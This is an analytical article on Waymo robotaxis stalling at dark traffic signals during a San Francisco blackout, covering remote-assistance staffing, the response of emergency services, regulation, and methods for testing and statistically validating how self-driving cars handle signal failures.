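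Waymo points out that some of these stops involved congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary merges rather than dark signals. The company also says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. The count therefore doesn't measure how many cars got stuck because a signal was dark.

Over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were parked out of the way. This matches the city's count of at least 63 retrievals, about 4 percent of the 1,593 stops. But a car that drove on after half an hour would count the same as one that drove on after two minutes, and Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long the cars had blocked traffic.

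### What the emergency services reported

The city's account focuses on a few stops that did the most harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo, calling its hotline for first responders 31 times and once waiting on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A deputy fire chief said at the hearing that a Waymo had entered an area cars were supposed to avoid and encroached on an emergency scene, so a firefighter had to deal with it.

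Waymo describes the effect on emergency services much more narrowly in its filing. The company says it can't speculate about the crews' experience and knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand. The city also counts two such removals, but the accounts still differ because a car can delay an ambulance without anyone having to move it.

At the hearing, Waymo accepted more of the criticism. Sam Cooper, who works on its incident response, said the company "did not perform well" and took responsibility for the communication gaps. Its representatives attributed the slow hotline to the surge in remote assistance requests. That suggests the two services shared staff or some other bottleneck, though an emergency line is most useful when it has its own capacity.

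### How many staff a blackout needs

*Little's law* gives the average number of staff who are busy at any time:

busy staff = requests per minute × minutes per request

By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Spread evenly over 11 hours, that is about 11 a minute. If every crossing produced one request for help and each request took a minute, about 11 staff would be busy on average.

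Eleven staff wouldn't be enough, though, because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying handling times, cars at this load would wait just over two minutes on average with 11 staff, and about two seconds with 15. A small staff shortage can therefore turn a brief check into a stop that the company has to report.

If requests rose to five times the average, there would be 53 a minute. If each took three minutes, because the intersections were jammed and the staff had more to look at, those requests would occupy about 159 people. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any given time, for 3,000 cars. Even if all 70 had ignored every other city, they could have answered only about 23 of the 53 requests a minute.

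The queue couldn't keep growing at that rate, since a waiting car doesn't reach another signal. The number waiting was also limited by the number of cars in the area, which was 829, with many already heading to a depot. Stalled cars would have blocked others, which might then have asked for help for a different reason.

The result depends heavily on inputs that Waymo hasn't published:

- **Requests per crossing.** By Waymo's account, its cars ask at only some dark signals. If only one crossing in three produced a request that reached a person, the peak would need 53 staff, not 159.
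- **The shape of the peak.** A fivefold peak lasting an hour would include about 3,200 crossings, nearly half the day's total.
- **Handling time.** At one minute per request instead of three, the fivefold peak would also need only 53 staff.
- **Staff on the night.** The figure of 70 dates from two months later and includes the Event Response Team.

The blackout could have overwhelmed the staff, so Waymo's account of a backlog is plausible, but the published numbers aren't enough to calculate how large the staff shortage was.

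Little's law also gives the average number of cars stopped at once. The 1,593 stops amount to about 2.4 a minute. If they lasted ten minutes on average, about 24 cars would have been stopped at once, and if they lasted 30 minutes, about 72. The peak must have been higher in either case, since the trouble was concentrated in the evening.

### What else could have caused the backlog

Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested other explanations, including that the outage might have taken down wireless communications and left the cars unable to receive advice. Waymo later said that requests arrived but were answered slowly, which doesn't fit a complete communications failure. A patchy connection could still have made each request take longer.

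The cars might also have received advice and rejected it. Neither the filing nor the reports from the hearing show how often that happened. A car that rejected advice and requested help again would add to the queue while staying stopped.

Poor triage seems more likely to have contributed. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a line and staff answer them in random order, the front car is answered third on average, and any cars answered earlier still can't move. Answering the front car first would free the line much sooner with the same number of staff. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage-type system for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier arrangements could have been better.

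The power failure at Waymo's own facilities may also have mattered. A video from that evening showed cars with hazard lights flashing outside a depot in the Mission District, where they added to the congestion.

### When a car should stop asking

A car should ask for help when the mistake it might prevent costs more than the wait. Suppose the car thinks its signal is dark, and q is the probability that the signal is actually working. Staff would catch a share r of these mistakes. A false go is as costly as H minutes of blocking the intersection, and the expected wait is w minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

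q × r × H > w, or q > w / (r × H)

If H is 1,000 and r is 0.9, the car should ask when the chance of a mistake is above about 0.1 percent for a one-minute wait, or about 2.2 percent for a 20-minute wait. Both values are illustrative. The value of H assumes that most wrong entries end without a crash because the car still checks for cross traffic.

In the earlier example of a known outage area, a car that saw no lit lamp had a 0.5 percent chance of being at a working signal. It should therefore ask staff for help if they can answer within a minute. If the queue is 20 minutes long, it should instead stop at the line, watch the cross traffic and take its turn. A fixed threshold for asking would be wrong in one of these cases.

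On an ordinary day, however, a car with no outage information and the same camera reading was 98 percent likely to be at a working signal. No realistic queue justifies entering the intersection on that evidence, so the car should look for more, take another route or pull over.

Each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. If 70 staff are all busy, a three-minute request delays each later request by about 2.6 seconds. With 200 cars behind it, that adds nearly nine minutes to their total wait. A car programmed to consider only its own wait will therefore ask for help too often.

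To use such a rule, the company would have to send every car an estimate of the current wait. The cars would also need a default for when that estimate stopped arriving, and a car with no connection should treat the wait as unlimited.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. By December, its fleet had grown too large for them. The company has since made two main changes.

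Internal alerts now warn Waymo when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. The filing's description suggests that the alerts start only when requests surge. In December, the surge began at 5 PM and Waymo suspended service 55 minutes later, so an alert at the start of the surge could have led to a suspension at most 55 minutes earlier. An alert based on the first dark signals would have given the company up to five hours to act.

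Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to all its cars at once. This addresses the main inefficiency in the old arrangement, in which staff may have had to give nearly the same answer thousands of times, since much of what a person adds at a dark signal is the knowledge that the whole district has lost power. If the marking removed 90 percent of requests, the peak in the earlier example would need about 16 staff instead of 159.

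It is unclear how much marking a region reduces requests in practice. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to Wang, but the filing describes only a reduction in requests. Cars would still need help with officers directing traffic, blocked lanes and other self-driving cars. The marking also removes a human check on the camera, so a car is more likely to drive through a working red light that the camera misses.

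Little public evidence shows how the marking performs in a large blackout. Two later events in San Francisco tested other parts of Waymo's response to district-wide problems. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours.

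A stopped electric car uses power for its computers and heating, so it can't wait indefinitely. If a car had 5 kilowatt-hours left and used 2.5 kilowatts while standing still (illustrative numbers), it would run flat in two hours. Software that keeps a car waiting in a queue should reserve enough charge for it to leave the road.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city again on 18 November 2026, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Both events show that a feature built for power cuts doesn't prevent a fleet from getting stuck for other reasons, but neither shows that the blackout marking fails.

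It's hard to say whether other companies would have coped better in December. The commission asked Waymo if other operators' cars had stalled similarly, but the filing contains no answer. A fair comparison would have to account for the size of each fleet and whether a person was in the driver's seat.

Companies also use remote staff differently. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which could help clear a blocked lane but requires a good connection. All seven companies, including Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to say how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't estimate how much work a blackout would create for any fleet's remote staff.

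### Whether to regulate remote staff

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to require proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake. Both told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

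In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens if a car fails to seek help when it should, can't stay safe while it waits, or gets bad advice that leads to harm. He doesn't object to remote help itself. The blackout is an example of unsafe waiting. In the Austin school bus case, bad advice led to a violation but no crash.

Markey's office found no federal standards for any of this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked NHTSA to investigate. He has also said he is working on legislation.

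His report emphasizes the connection delay between cars and staff. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Such a delay could matter if a moving car depended on an immediate answer, but it hardly matters when a car is stopped at a dark signal. The problem in the blackout was a shortage of answers from staff, and a two-minute wait in a queue is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

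Waymo replies that its staff advise the cars, which drive themselves, so a staff shortage doesn't leave a car without a driver. It told the commission in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that these rules should address. It also opposed a required response time for customer support, which helps passengers and is separate from the staff who advise the cars. It argued that needs will change as fleets grow and cars handle more problems without help, and that a fixed standard would limit innovation.

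This reply is partly convincing. A required ratio of staff to cars would be a poor rule, because the number of staff a fleet needs depends on how many requests its cars send and how long each takes. A fleet whose cars asked for help half as often would need half as many staff. Waymo's published figures work out to one staff member for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal afternoon but far too few in a blackout.

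The claim that cars can drive without advice is a weaker argument against oversight, because Waymo's cars were designed to wait for an answer and some blocked the road while waiting. A requirement could instead apply to the outcome, for example by making a company show that its cars can clear an intersection or leave the travel lane within a set time, even when remote staff are overloaded or the connection is down. The company could meet it by adding staff, reducing requests for help or improving the fallback. Smith also wants local officials involved in planning for such emergencies, because their crews deal with the stalled cars.

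Regulators would need data to enforce any of these rules. At a state conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it voluntarily published the count of stops and the timeline in its filing. It hasn't published how many requests its cars sent during the blackout, how many staff were on duty to answer them, or how long the cars waited.

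## Testing the system and judging the evidence

After December 2025, Waymo changed how its cars and staff handle blackouts, but waiting for another large outage would be a bad way to find out whether the changes work. A developer can test most of the behaviour beforehand, starting with tests that are easy to repeat and ending with a drill for the whole fleet.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What counts as a pass |
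|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detector alone | Wrong readings of dark, flashing or hidden lamps | Whether the car acts on the reading | Error limits met for each signal state |
| Edited recordings | Plans that ignore the lamp | Anything that depends on how others respond | The right plan for every version of a scene |
| Simulation | Wrong manoeuvres and bad timing | Errors that the simulator and the car share | No false go, and few false stops |
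| Closed course | Problems with real lamps, cameras and brakes | Unusual drivers and streets | Every run within limits set beforehand |
| Fleet drill | Queues for staff, blocked streets, lost messages | Rare detector errors | Streets stay passable when staff are overloaded |

### Testing the detector alone

Images of dark signals are scarce, so a developer may have to make them. *TigAug* describes a tool that edits real traffic-light images and derives the correct label for each new image from the original's label. The detector should still report the same signal after the tool adds fog, but it should report green after the tool turns a red lamp green.

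The researchers applied 12 kinds of edit to two datasets and tested four detectors. Mean average precision fell by 39.8 percent on average, with the largest drops for rotated signals and motion blur. Adding edited images to the training data raised the scores on edited test images by 67.5 percent and barely changed the scores on the originals. But the training and test images had the same kinds of edit, so this gain doesn't show that the retrained detectors would handle a new kind.

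None of the 12 edits switches a lamp off. A developer could add an edit that does, along with the rule that the detector should then report "off". Reviewers judged 27.9 percent of the edited images unnatural, and removing those images from the training data made little difference to the scores on real images. That may not hold for unlit lamps, because if the editing left a faint glow around each lens, a detector could learn to look for the glow.

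The pass mark should limit how often the detector reports a working signal as dark, because this error leads the car to proceed when it should wait. Suppose the limit is one such error per 1,000 hidden signals. Even if the detector made no errors, the test would need about 3,000 independent clips of hidden signals to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the limit.

### The same scene lit, dark and flashing

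Reading a signal correctly is useful only if the planner responds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the camera image and rerunning the planner with the same route and recent motion. In one selected example, changing a green light to red changed the planned path from driving forward to a full stop. The paper doesn't report an edit that makes a signal dark or flashing.

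The researchers also measured what the planner's internal features depended on, using 9,000 images with several routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation, compared with 26.1 percent for the route and 24.0 percent for past motion. Another 18.5 percent came from the image combined with the other inputs. Since past motion had so much influence, a tester should repeat each signal edit with the car approaching at several speeds.

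Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter method in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the self-driving car's path in real recordings, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The object appears consistently in every camera view and earlier frame that the model receives. They compared the model's plans with and without the object, and scored both plans in the scene that contains it. The score for the plan made without the object shows what would have happened if the model had ignored it.

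All six models tested reacted weakly. Even in the best case for a standing pedestrian, with the car two seconds away, Alpamayo 1.5 produced an unsafe plan 62 percent of the time. The Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their written reasoning but didn't act on it. A test of dark signals should therefore score the planned path, regardless of the model's written reasoning about the signal.

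Tests should also measure which way a car's plan changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does this because a lower score doesn't show whether a driving model has become more or less cautious. In California, the plan should include a stop when the signal is dark but not when it is green. The tester also needs a control version in which the editor changes the pixels around the signal but leaves the lamp lit. Otherwise, a model that brakes whenever an image looks edited could pass the dark-signal test.

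A test of flashing signals needs enough frames to show the flash. A lamp that flashes 60 times a minute can be dark for half a second at a time. The Alpamayo models normally receive frames 0.1 seconds apart, so four consecutive frames cover only 0.3 seconds and could all fall in the dark phase. A flashing yellow signal would then look identical to a dark one. California requires a stop at the dark signal but not at the flashing yellow, so no planner could get both right from those frames alone.

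Editors may also fail to switch a lamp off. In *Making the World React Realistically*, which tests edits to vehicle lights, the best editor succeeded in 95.0 percent of attempts to turn brake lights on but only 75.5 percent of attempts to turn them off. The worst managed 13.9 percent. If a quarter of the supposedly dark signals in a test were still green, a perfect driver would appear to fail in a quarter of the scenes. Someone should check that each edited signal is dark before the scene goes into the test.

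A scene should count as passed only if the car plans correctly in all of its versions, because separate averages for each version could hide that a model stops at nearly everything.

### Published benchmarks and simulators

Recordings can't show what happens after the car chooses differently from the original driver. In a closed-loop simulation, other vehicles can respond to the car, which then has to deal with their responses. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 barely test working signals, let alone broken ones.

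*LaWanle* (2026) reports that the simulator HUGSIM has no traffic-light state and that another, AlpaSim, maps traffic lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes. In the paper's tests on a third simulator, Odyssey, models ran between 32 and 59 percent of the red lights they met. Each model had only one run and met a few dozen red lights, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if a model runs a third of working red lights, a tester can't attribute its failure at a dark signal to the missing light.

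Overall scores can also hide improvements. *DriveZero* (2026) notes that the standard score in nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, leaves out traffic-light violations. Rewarding a driving model for obeying red lights cut its violation rate from 3.88 to 2.03 percent, but all six of its overall scores fell, so choosing between the two versions by those scores would favor the one that ran more red lights.

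*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports the closest published test to a stuck signal, in which a model called LMDrive faced a constant red light. LMDrive ran the light whether it started from a standstill or at 4 metres per second, and in the second case it also turned right instead of going straight.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test modelled on a driving-licence exam. The open-source system Autoware.Universe passed all 40 of the test's traffic-signal cases in simulation. Even if the cases were independent, 40 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 percent. The paper gives one result for all the signal cases together, so it doesn't show how the software handles a dark signal.

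*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests seven driving models on 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change. The models' average success rate fell by 22.8 percent on the changed routes. The main results don't include a dark or flashing signal, but some of the changes resemble other kinds of broken infrastructure.

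When the researchers covered parts of stop signs with snow, stickers and other textures, three of the four models they examined closely were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, broke the stop rule in 33 percent of scenarios, up from 6 percent, because it stopped too far from the line. Changes to construction sites affected the models more. Removing the main warning sign cut one model's score from 33 out of 100 to zero. Removing the cones cut another's from 100 to zero, even though the simulator had given that model the exact position of every object. The models had apparently learned to respond to one familiar item rather than to the blocked lane.

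A developer could use the same pairing for dark signals, since CARLA's traffic lights have an "off" state. Gerstenecker and colleagues also check that a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state can complete each new scenario. The same check would show whether traffic at a simulated dark intersection ever leaves a gap the car can use.

### A full scenario with its pass marks

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated intersection that would suit such a test. The self-driving car starts 250 metres away and must find a safe gap in crossing traffic that has right of way. The scenario below keeps that starting distance and adds signal faults. Its other numbers are illustrative.

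A driverless car approaches a Californian intersection at 30 mph. The intersection is 15 metres across and the car is 5 metres long. Another vehicle approaches from the left at 35 mph. The tester changes one setting at a time:

- The signal is in one of the five states in the table.
- The crossing driver either yields where the law requires it or keeps going.
- The crossing vehicle is 30, 60 or 120 metres away when the car reaches the line.
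- The test takes place in daylight, at dusk or at night.
- The next intersection has a visible green light or none.
- Remote staff answer within 10 seconds or not at all.

| Car's signal | Correct behaviour | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Continue, unless the crossing driver is running the red | Enters in front of a driver who clearly isn't stopping | Stops with the way clear |
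| Dark | Stop, then take a turn | Doesn't stop, or enters without a safe gap | Still waiting 10 seconds after its turn comes |
| Flashing red on every approach | Stop, then take a turn | Doesn't stop, or enters without a safe gap | Still waiting 10 seconds after its turn comes |
| Red, hidden by a branch | Hold and look for more evidence | Enters against the red | No request for help or new route within a minute |
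| Stuck on red | Hold, then ask for help or reroute | Enters against the red | No request for help or new route after three minutes |

The settings give 360 combinations. In the two red versions, the crossing driver has a green light and doesn't have to yield, so the yield setting makes no difference, which leaves 288 distinct cases.

A gap is safe if the car leaves the intersection at least two seconds before the crossing vehicle arrives. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 4.5 seconds to travel the 20 metres required for its rear bumper to clear the intersection. The crossing vehicle therefore has to be at least 6.5 seconds away, which is about 100 metres at 35 mph. The car may go at once if that vehicle is 120 metres away, but not if it is 60 metres away and still travelling at 35 mph.

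When the signal is dark and the crossing vehicle is 60 metres away at 35 mph, a driver who doesn't stop will reach the intersection in 3.8 seconds, before a self-driving car that enters immediately can clear it. A driver who means to stop has to brake at only about 2 metres per second squared, so the two may look the same at first. After one second, the braking driver has slowed to about 30 mph, while the other hasn't slowed at all. A self-driving car that waits and watches can go ahead of the braking driver and let the other through. One that enters immediately will fail the version in which the driver doesn't stop, and one that waits until the street is empty will fail others.

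I would pass a system only if it never goes when it should stop in any valid run, and stops needlessly in no more than 1 percent of valid runs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* discards runs in which the simulator crashes. That is sensible, but the tester should report the number of discarded runs, since the simulator might crash more often in crowded scenes.

### Test scenes from a world model

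Writing hundreds of scenes by hand takes time, so developers also generate them. Waymo (2026) introduced a world model for this purpose. It is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can set the road layout, the state of the signals and the behaviour of other road users.

Waymo should therefore be able to simulate a blackout. Its published examples include a tornado, a lion and a flooded cul-de-sac, but no dark signal, and the company gives no measurements of how realistic the simulations are. Transport Topics reports that a Waymo spokesperson declined to say whether the company had simulated mass power outages, but said the model "can simulate virtually any scene".

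The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of the scene as Waymo's own sensors would record it. Footage from real blackouts would be a good starting point for tests, because the other drivers would at first behave as they did in the real event.

Realism checks need to cover how traffic behaves as well as how it looks. *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark for generated roadside video, treats visual quality as secondary, so realistic images can't make up for incorrect traffic behavior. Its paired tests check whether an edit to the scene changes when vehicles enter, how long they wait or the order in which they pass, as it should. For a generated video of a California intersection with dark signals, the equivalent test would check whether drivers start taking turns.

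*Making the World React Realistically* compares simulated drivers with recorded ones. In World Engine, an earlier system, simulated drivers began to react at about the right time but reacted too strongly. Their median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 metres per second squared, about twice the 2.3 in the recordings. That error could hide a false go, because a simulated driver might brake hard enough to avoid a car that a real driver would hit. The new method brought the simulated behaviour 85 percent closer to the recordings on the paper's main measure. Few researchers make such comparisons. In the 2025 survey *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, only 11.6 percent of the studies addressed simulation realism and the gap to real driving.

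Test scores are also less reliable if the generator and the self-driving car learned from the same recordings. Suppose that 5 percent of real drivers don't stop at a dark signal, but the shared data contain so few blackouts that the generator produces such drivers only 0.5 percent of the time. In 1,000 encounters, the car would face 5 of them instead of 50. If the car had also learned to expect too few of these drivers, the test would rarely expose the mistake, and the car would score highly because the generator shared it.

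Waymo's generator may be less exposed to this risk because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos before Waymo adapted it to driving. But that set may include videos from other countries in which drivers correctly keep moving past a dark signal, and the generator could reproduce that behaviour in scenes set in San Francisco.

The best protection is to keep some blackout recordings out of both training sets. The developer can then check whether drivers in the generated scenes stop as often as those in the recordings and accept similar gaps. A second simulator whose traffic follows hand-written rules would also help, since its errors should be different.

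### Closed-course trials

On a closed course, staff can cut the power to a real signal as a real car approaches. The trial includes details that a simulator may get wrong, such as headlights reflecting off an unlit lens, an LED lamp that flickers on camera, or longer braking distances on a wet road. Staff can also safely repeat the hand-signal crash there, using a bus to hide the officer and a soft dummy to replace the crossing vehicle.

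On a closed course, the other drivers follow a script. The car may also pass the same few signals many times, so staff should move the signals between runs and leave some of them off the car's map.

Even a long series of trials can't show that failures are rare. Sixty independent runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5 percent. The trials are more useful as a check on the simulator. The developer can run the same 60 cases on the course and in the simulator, then compare where the car stops, when it decides to go and which cases it fails. If the real car repeatedly enters the intersection a second earlier than the simulated one, the simulation results aren't reliable, even if nothing went wrong on the course.

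A sensible pass mark requires that the car never proceeds when it should wait, never exceeds a waiting limit, and matches its simulated behaviour within margins the developer set before the trial.

### A drill for the whole fleet

None of these tests puts hundreds of cars in the same queue for help. A company can test this by having its real staff answer requests from several hundred simulated cars while a few dozen real ones drive on a closed site, since blacking out a district for practice isn't realistic. Based on the December blackout, a first test could use about 800 cars.

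The organisers can then add problems. For example, an outage notice might arrive 15 minutes late, a third of the cars might lose their connection, police might take over three intersections, or a fire engine might need to get through a blocked street. Someone playing a city dispatcher could also call the company's hotline without warning.

The pass marks should cover what happens on the street. For example, a test could require that no car blocks a lane for more than two minutes, that staff clear a path for a fire engine within one minute, and that someone answers the hotline within 30 seconds. These limits are illustrative. Measuring only how fast staff answer would miss a car that receives good advice but can't move because another robotaxi is in front of it.

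A drill with 800 cars counts as only one test of the queue, since all the cars share it. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of such drills would succeed, a company would need 59 successes in a row. It can run most of them with simulated staff and use a few live drills to check the simulation's assumptions. It should also keep raising the number of requests until waits exceed two minutes, because a city can learn more from knowing that limit than from a single successful drill.

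City agencies should take part in the live drills. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to join a federally funded project to develop communication protocols and plans for major emergencies. A joint drill would let Waymo and the agencies test those protocols before an emergency.

### What 7,000 crossings can show

The largest published body of evidence from real dark signals is Waymo's count of more than 7,000 crossings on the day of the blackout. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that all 7,000 went correctly and that each was independent, so that the result of one gave no information about the next. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

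(1 − p)^7000 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 0.00043, or 1 in 2,300. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of crossings.

The crossings weren't independent, however. Cars at the same intersection saw the same signal against the same background, and they had the same software. If a tree or a bright shop sign made one car misread the signal, it could affect the next car too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

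effective crossings = total crossings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of crossings at each intersection, and ρ is the correlation between their results. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all crossings at an intersection have the same result. Waymo hasn't published how many crossings took place at each intersection, so the table uses an assumed 200 intersections with 35 crossings each.

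| Correlation | Effective crossings | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | 1 in 530 |
| 0.3 | About 625 | 1 in 210 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 in 67 |

A failure rate of 1 in 530 would mean about 13 wrong crossings in 7,000. The correlation is a guess. A developer can't estimate it from a record without failures, but could use more common events, such as requests for help, and measure how much they clustered at particular intersections.

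Waymo doesn't claim zero failures either. It said in its filing that its cars recognised inactive signals in the "vast majority" of situations. If that meant 99 percent, there would have been about 70 failures per 7,000 situations. A single failure would loosen the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 530 to about 1 in 340, assuming a correlation of 0.1.

The count of 7,000 also includes only cars that crossed, not any that waited at the line until someone retrieved them, so it can't be used to set an upper limit on false stops. All the crossings took place in one city on one day, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would do in a storm or with a later software version.

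To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 independent crossings without a failure. If it tested 35 crossings at each intersection, and results at the same intersection had a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 132,000. With 5 crossings at each intersection and the same correlation, it would need about 42,000, so testing at many intersections is better than sending more cars through the same ones.

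Road testing alone is an even less practical way to prove overall safety. Popov and colleagues estimate that an average driver in Germany has about one accident every 100,000 hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a car does better would take about 300,000 hours without an accident, and very few of those hours would include a dark traffic signal. They argue that developers need good grounds for confidence before they have driven that many hours.

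### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448 is one of two standards that describe how a developer might assemble this evidence. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A typical case is a detector that works as designed but misses an unlit lamp.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must identify the conditions that trigger hazards, reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and keep monitoring for both after release. A citywide signal failure may once have counted as unknown, but robotaxi companies have not reasonably been able to treat it as unknown since December 2025.

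UL 4600 calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Koopman, who wants proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake, led the work on the standard. A company that claimed its cars handled dark signals safely would have to support the claim for all the conditions in which the cars are designed to operate, and its evidence would have to cover the role of remote staff. It would also have to choose measurements that could show the claim to be false once the cars are in service, such as waiting times during an outage, and have the case independently assessed.

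Neither standard specifies how many dark signals a car has to cross or how many failures are acceptable. This allows different designs, but a company could also set itself an easy target. Both standards are voluntary in the United States unless a regulator or contract requires them.

### What regulators require

California's deployment rules have required companies to state where and in what conditions their cars can drive themselves. Companies have also had to state how a car reacts when it leaves those conditions, for example by moving out of the travel lanes or stopping in a minimal risk condition. A company can describe this reaction without showing that hundreds of cars could carry it out on the same evening.

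The state's rules on emergency directions are more specific. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose main provisions apply from July 2026, emergency officials can send a company a message marking an area on the map, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The company also has to staff an emergency phone line. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. SFCTA reports that city officials expect Waymo to follow these protocols. The law addresses much of what went wrong between Waymo and the city's dispatchers in December, but it doesn't set a test for dark signals or limit how long a car may wait for remote staff.

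US federal vehicle safety standards have mainly covered equipment such as brakes and lamps, and they don't include a driving test at a failed signal. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA can investigate defects, require crash reports and oversee recalls, so most federal scrutiny comes after something has gone wrong on the road.

United Nations regulations apply in countries that adopt them, including Japan and much of Europe but not the United States. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars that still have a driver. The system must detect when it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring in service. The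 duty to obey a police officer comes from each country's traffic law, which the system must follow.

An approval authority could use the safety case to ask about outages, but only if it thought to do so. It would be simpler to require every company to submit the results of a fleet drill, including the load at which its system failed.

### Checking that a fix has held

After fixing a failure, the developer should turn it into a permanent set of tests by replaying the sensor recording with different traffic and lighting. The whole set can then be run before every release. Otherwise, a later update might bring the fault back, particularly in an end-to-end model, where new training can change behaviour unintentionally.

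The next step is to measure failures per relevant encounter on the road rather than per mile, because a car could drive thousands of miles without meeting a dark signal. Suppose cars mishandled 1 in 500 dark signals before a fix. If the fix did nothing, they would have a 37 percent chance of getting through the next 500 without a failure. It would take about 1,500 independent crossings to bring that chance down to 5 percent. A fleet that met 10 dark signals a day would need five months to make that many crossings.

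Waymo finished its work-zone update in June but recorded more cases of its cars entering closed lanes in October. A period with few or no incidents soon after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update worked.

A company can get evidence sooner by arranging encounters with dark signals. A city could switch off a signal at three in the morning once a month, with staff standing by, and let several cars approach from different directions. The cars shouldn't receive advance notice, or the test would measure how well they respond to a warning.

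The company also has to check whether reducing one kind of error increases another. A car that stops more readily is less likely to drive through a dark signal when it should wait, but it may also brake at working green lights. Waymo's blackout marking carries the opposite risk, that cars will go when they should stop, and Waymo couldn't detect those errors from a fall in requests for help. It would have to review a sample of crossings in marked areas, including signals that still had power, and confirm that the marking disappears when the power returns.

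Before releasing the fix, the company should decide what result would make it withdraw the fix or restrict the cars again. One confirmed case of a car wrongly proceeding at a hidden red light might be enough. If managers decide this after seeing the results, they may be tempted to explain a failure away.

Outsiders need some of these records to check the company's conclusion. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when the company would have more capacity to respond, according to SFCTA. A regulator could require a company to log each time one of its cars reaches a dark signal in a large outage, with the camera reading, how long the car waited, any advice it received and what it did next. The log should include cars that never crossed the intersection.
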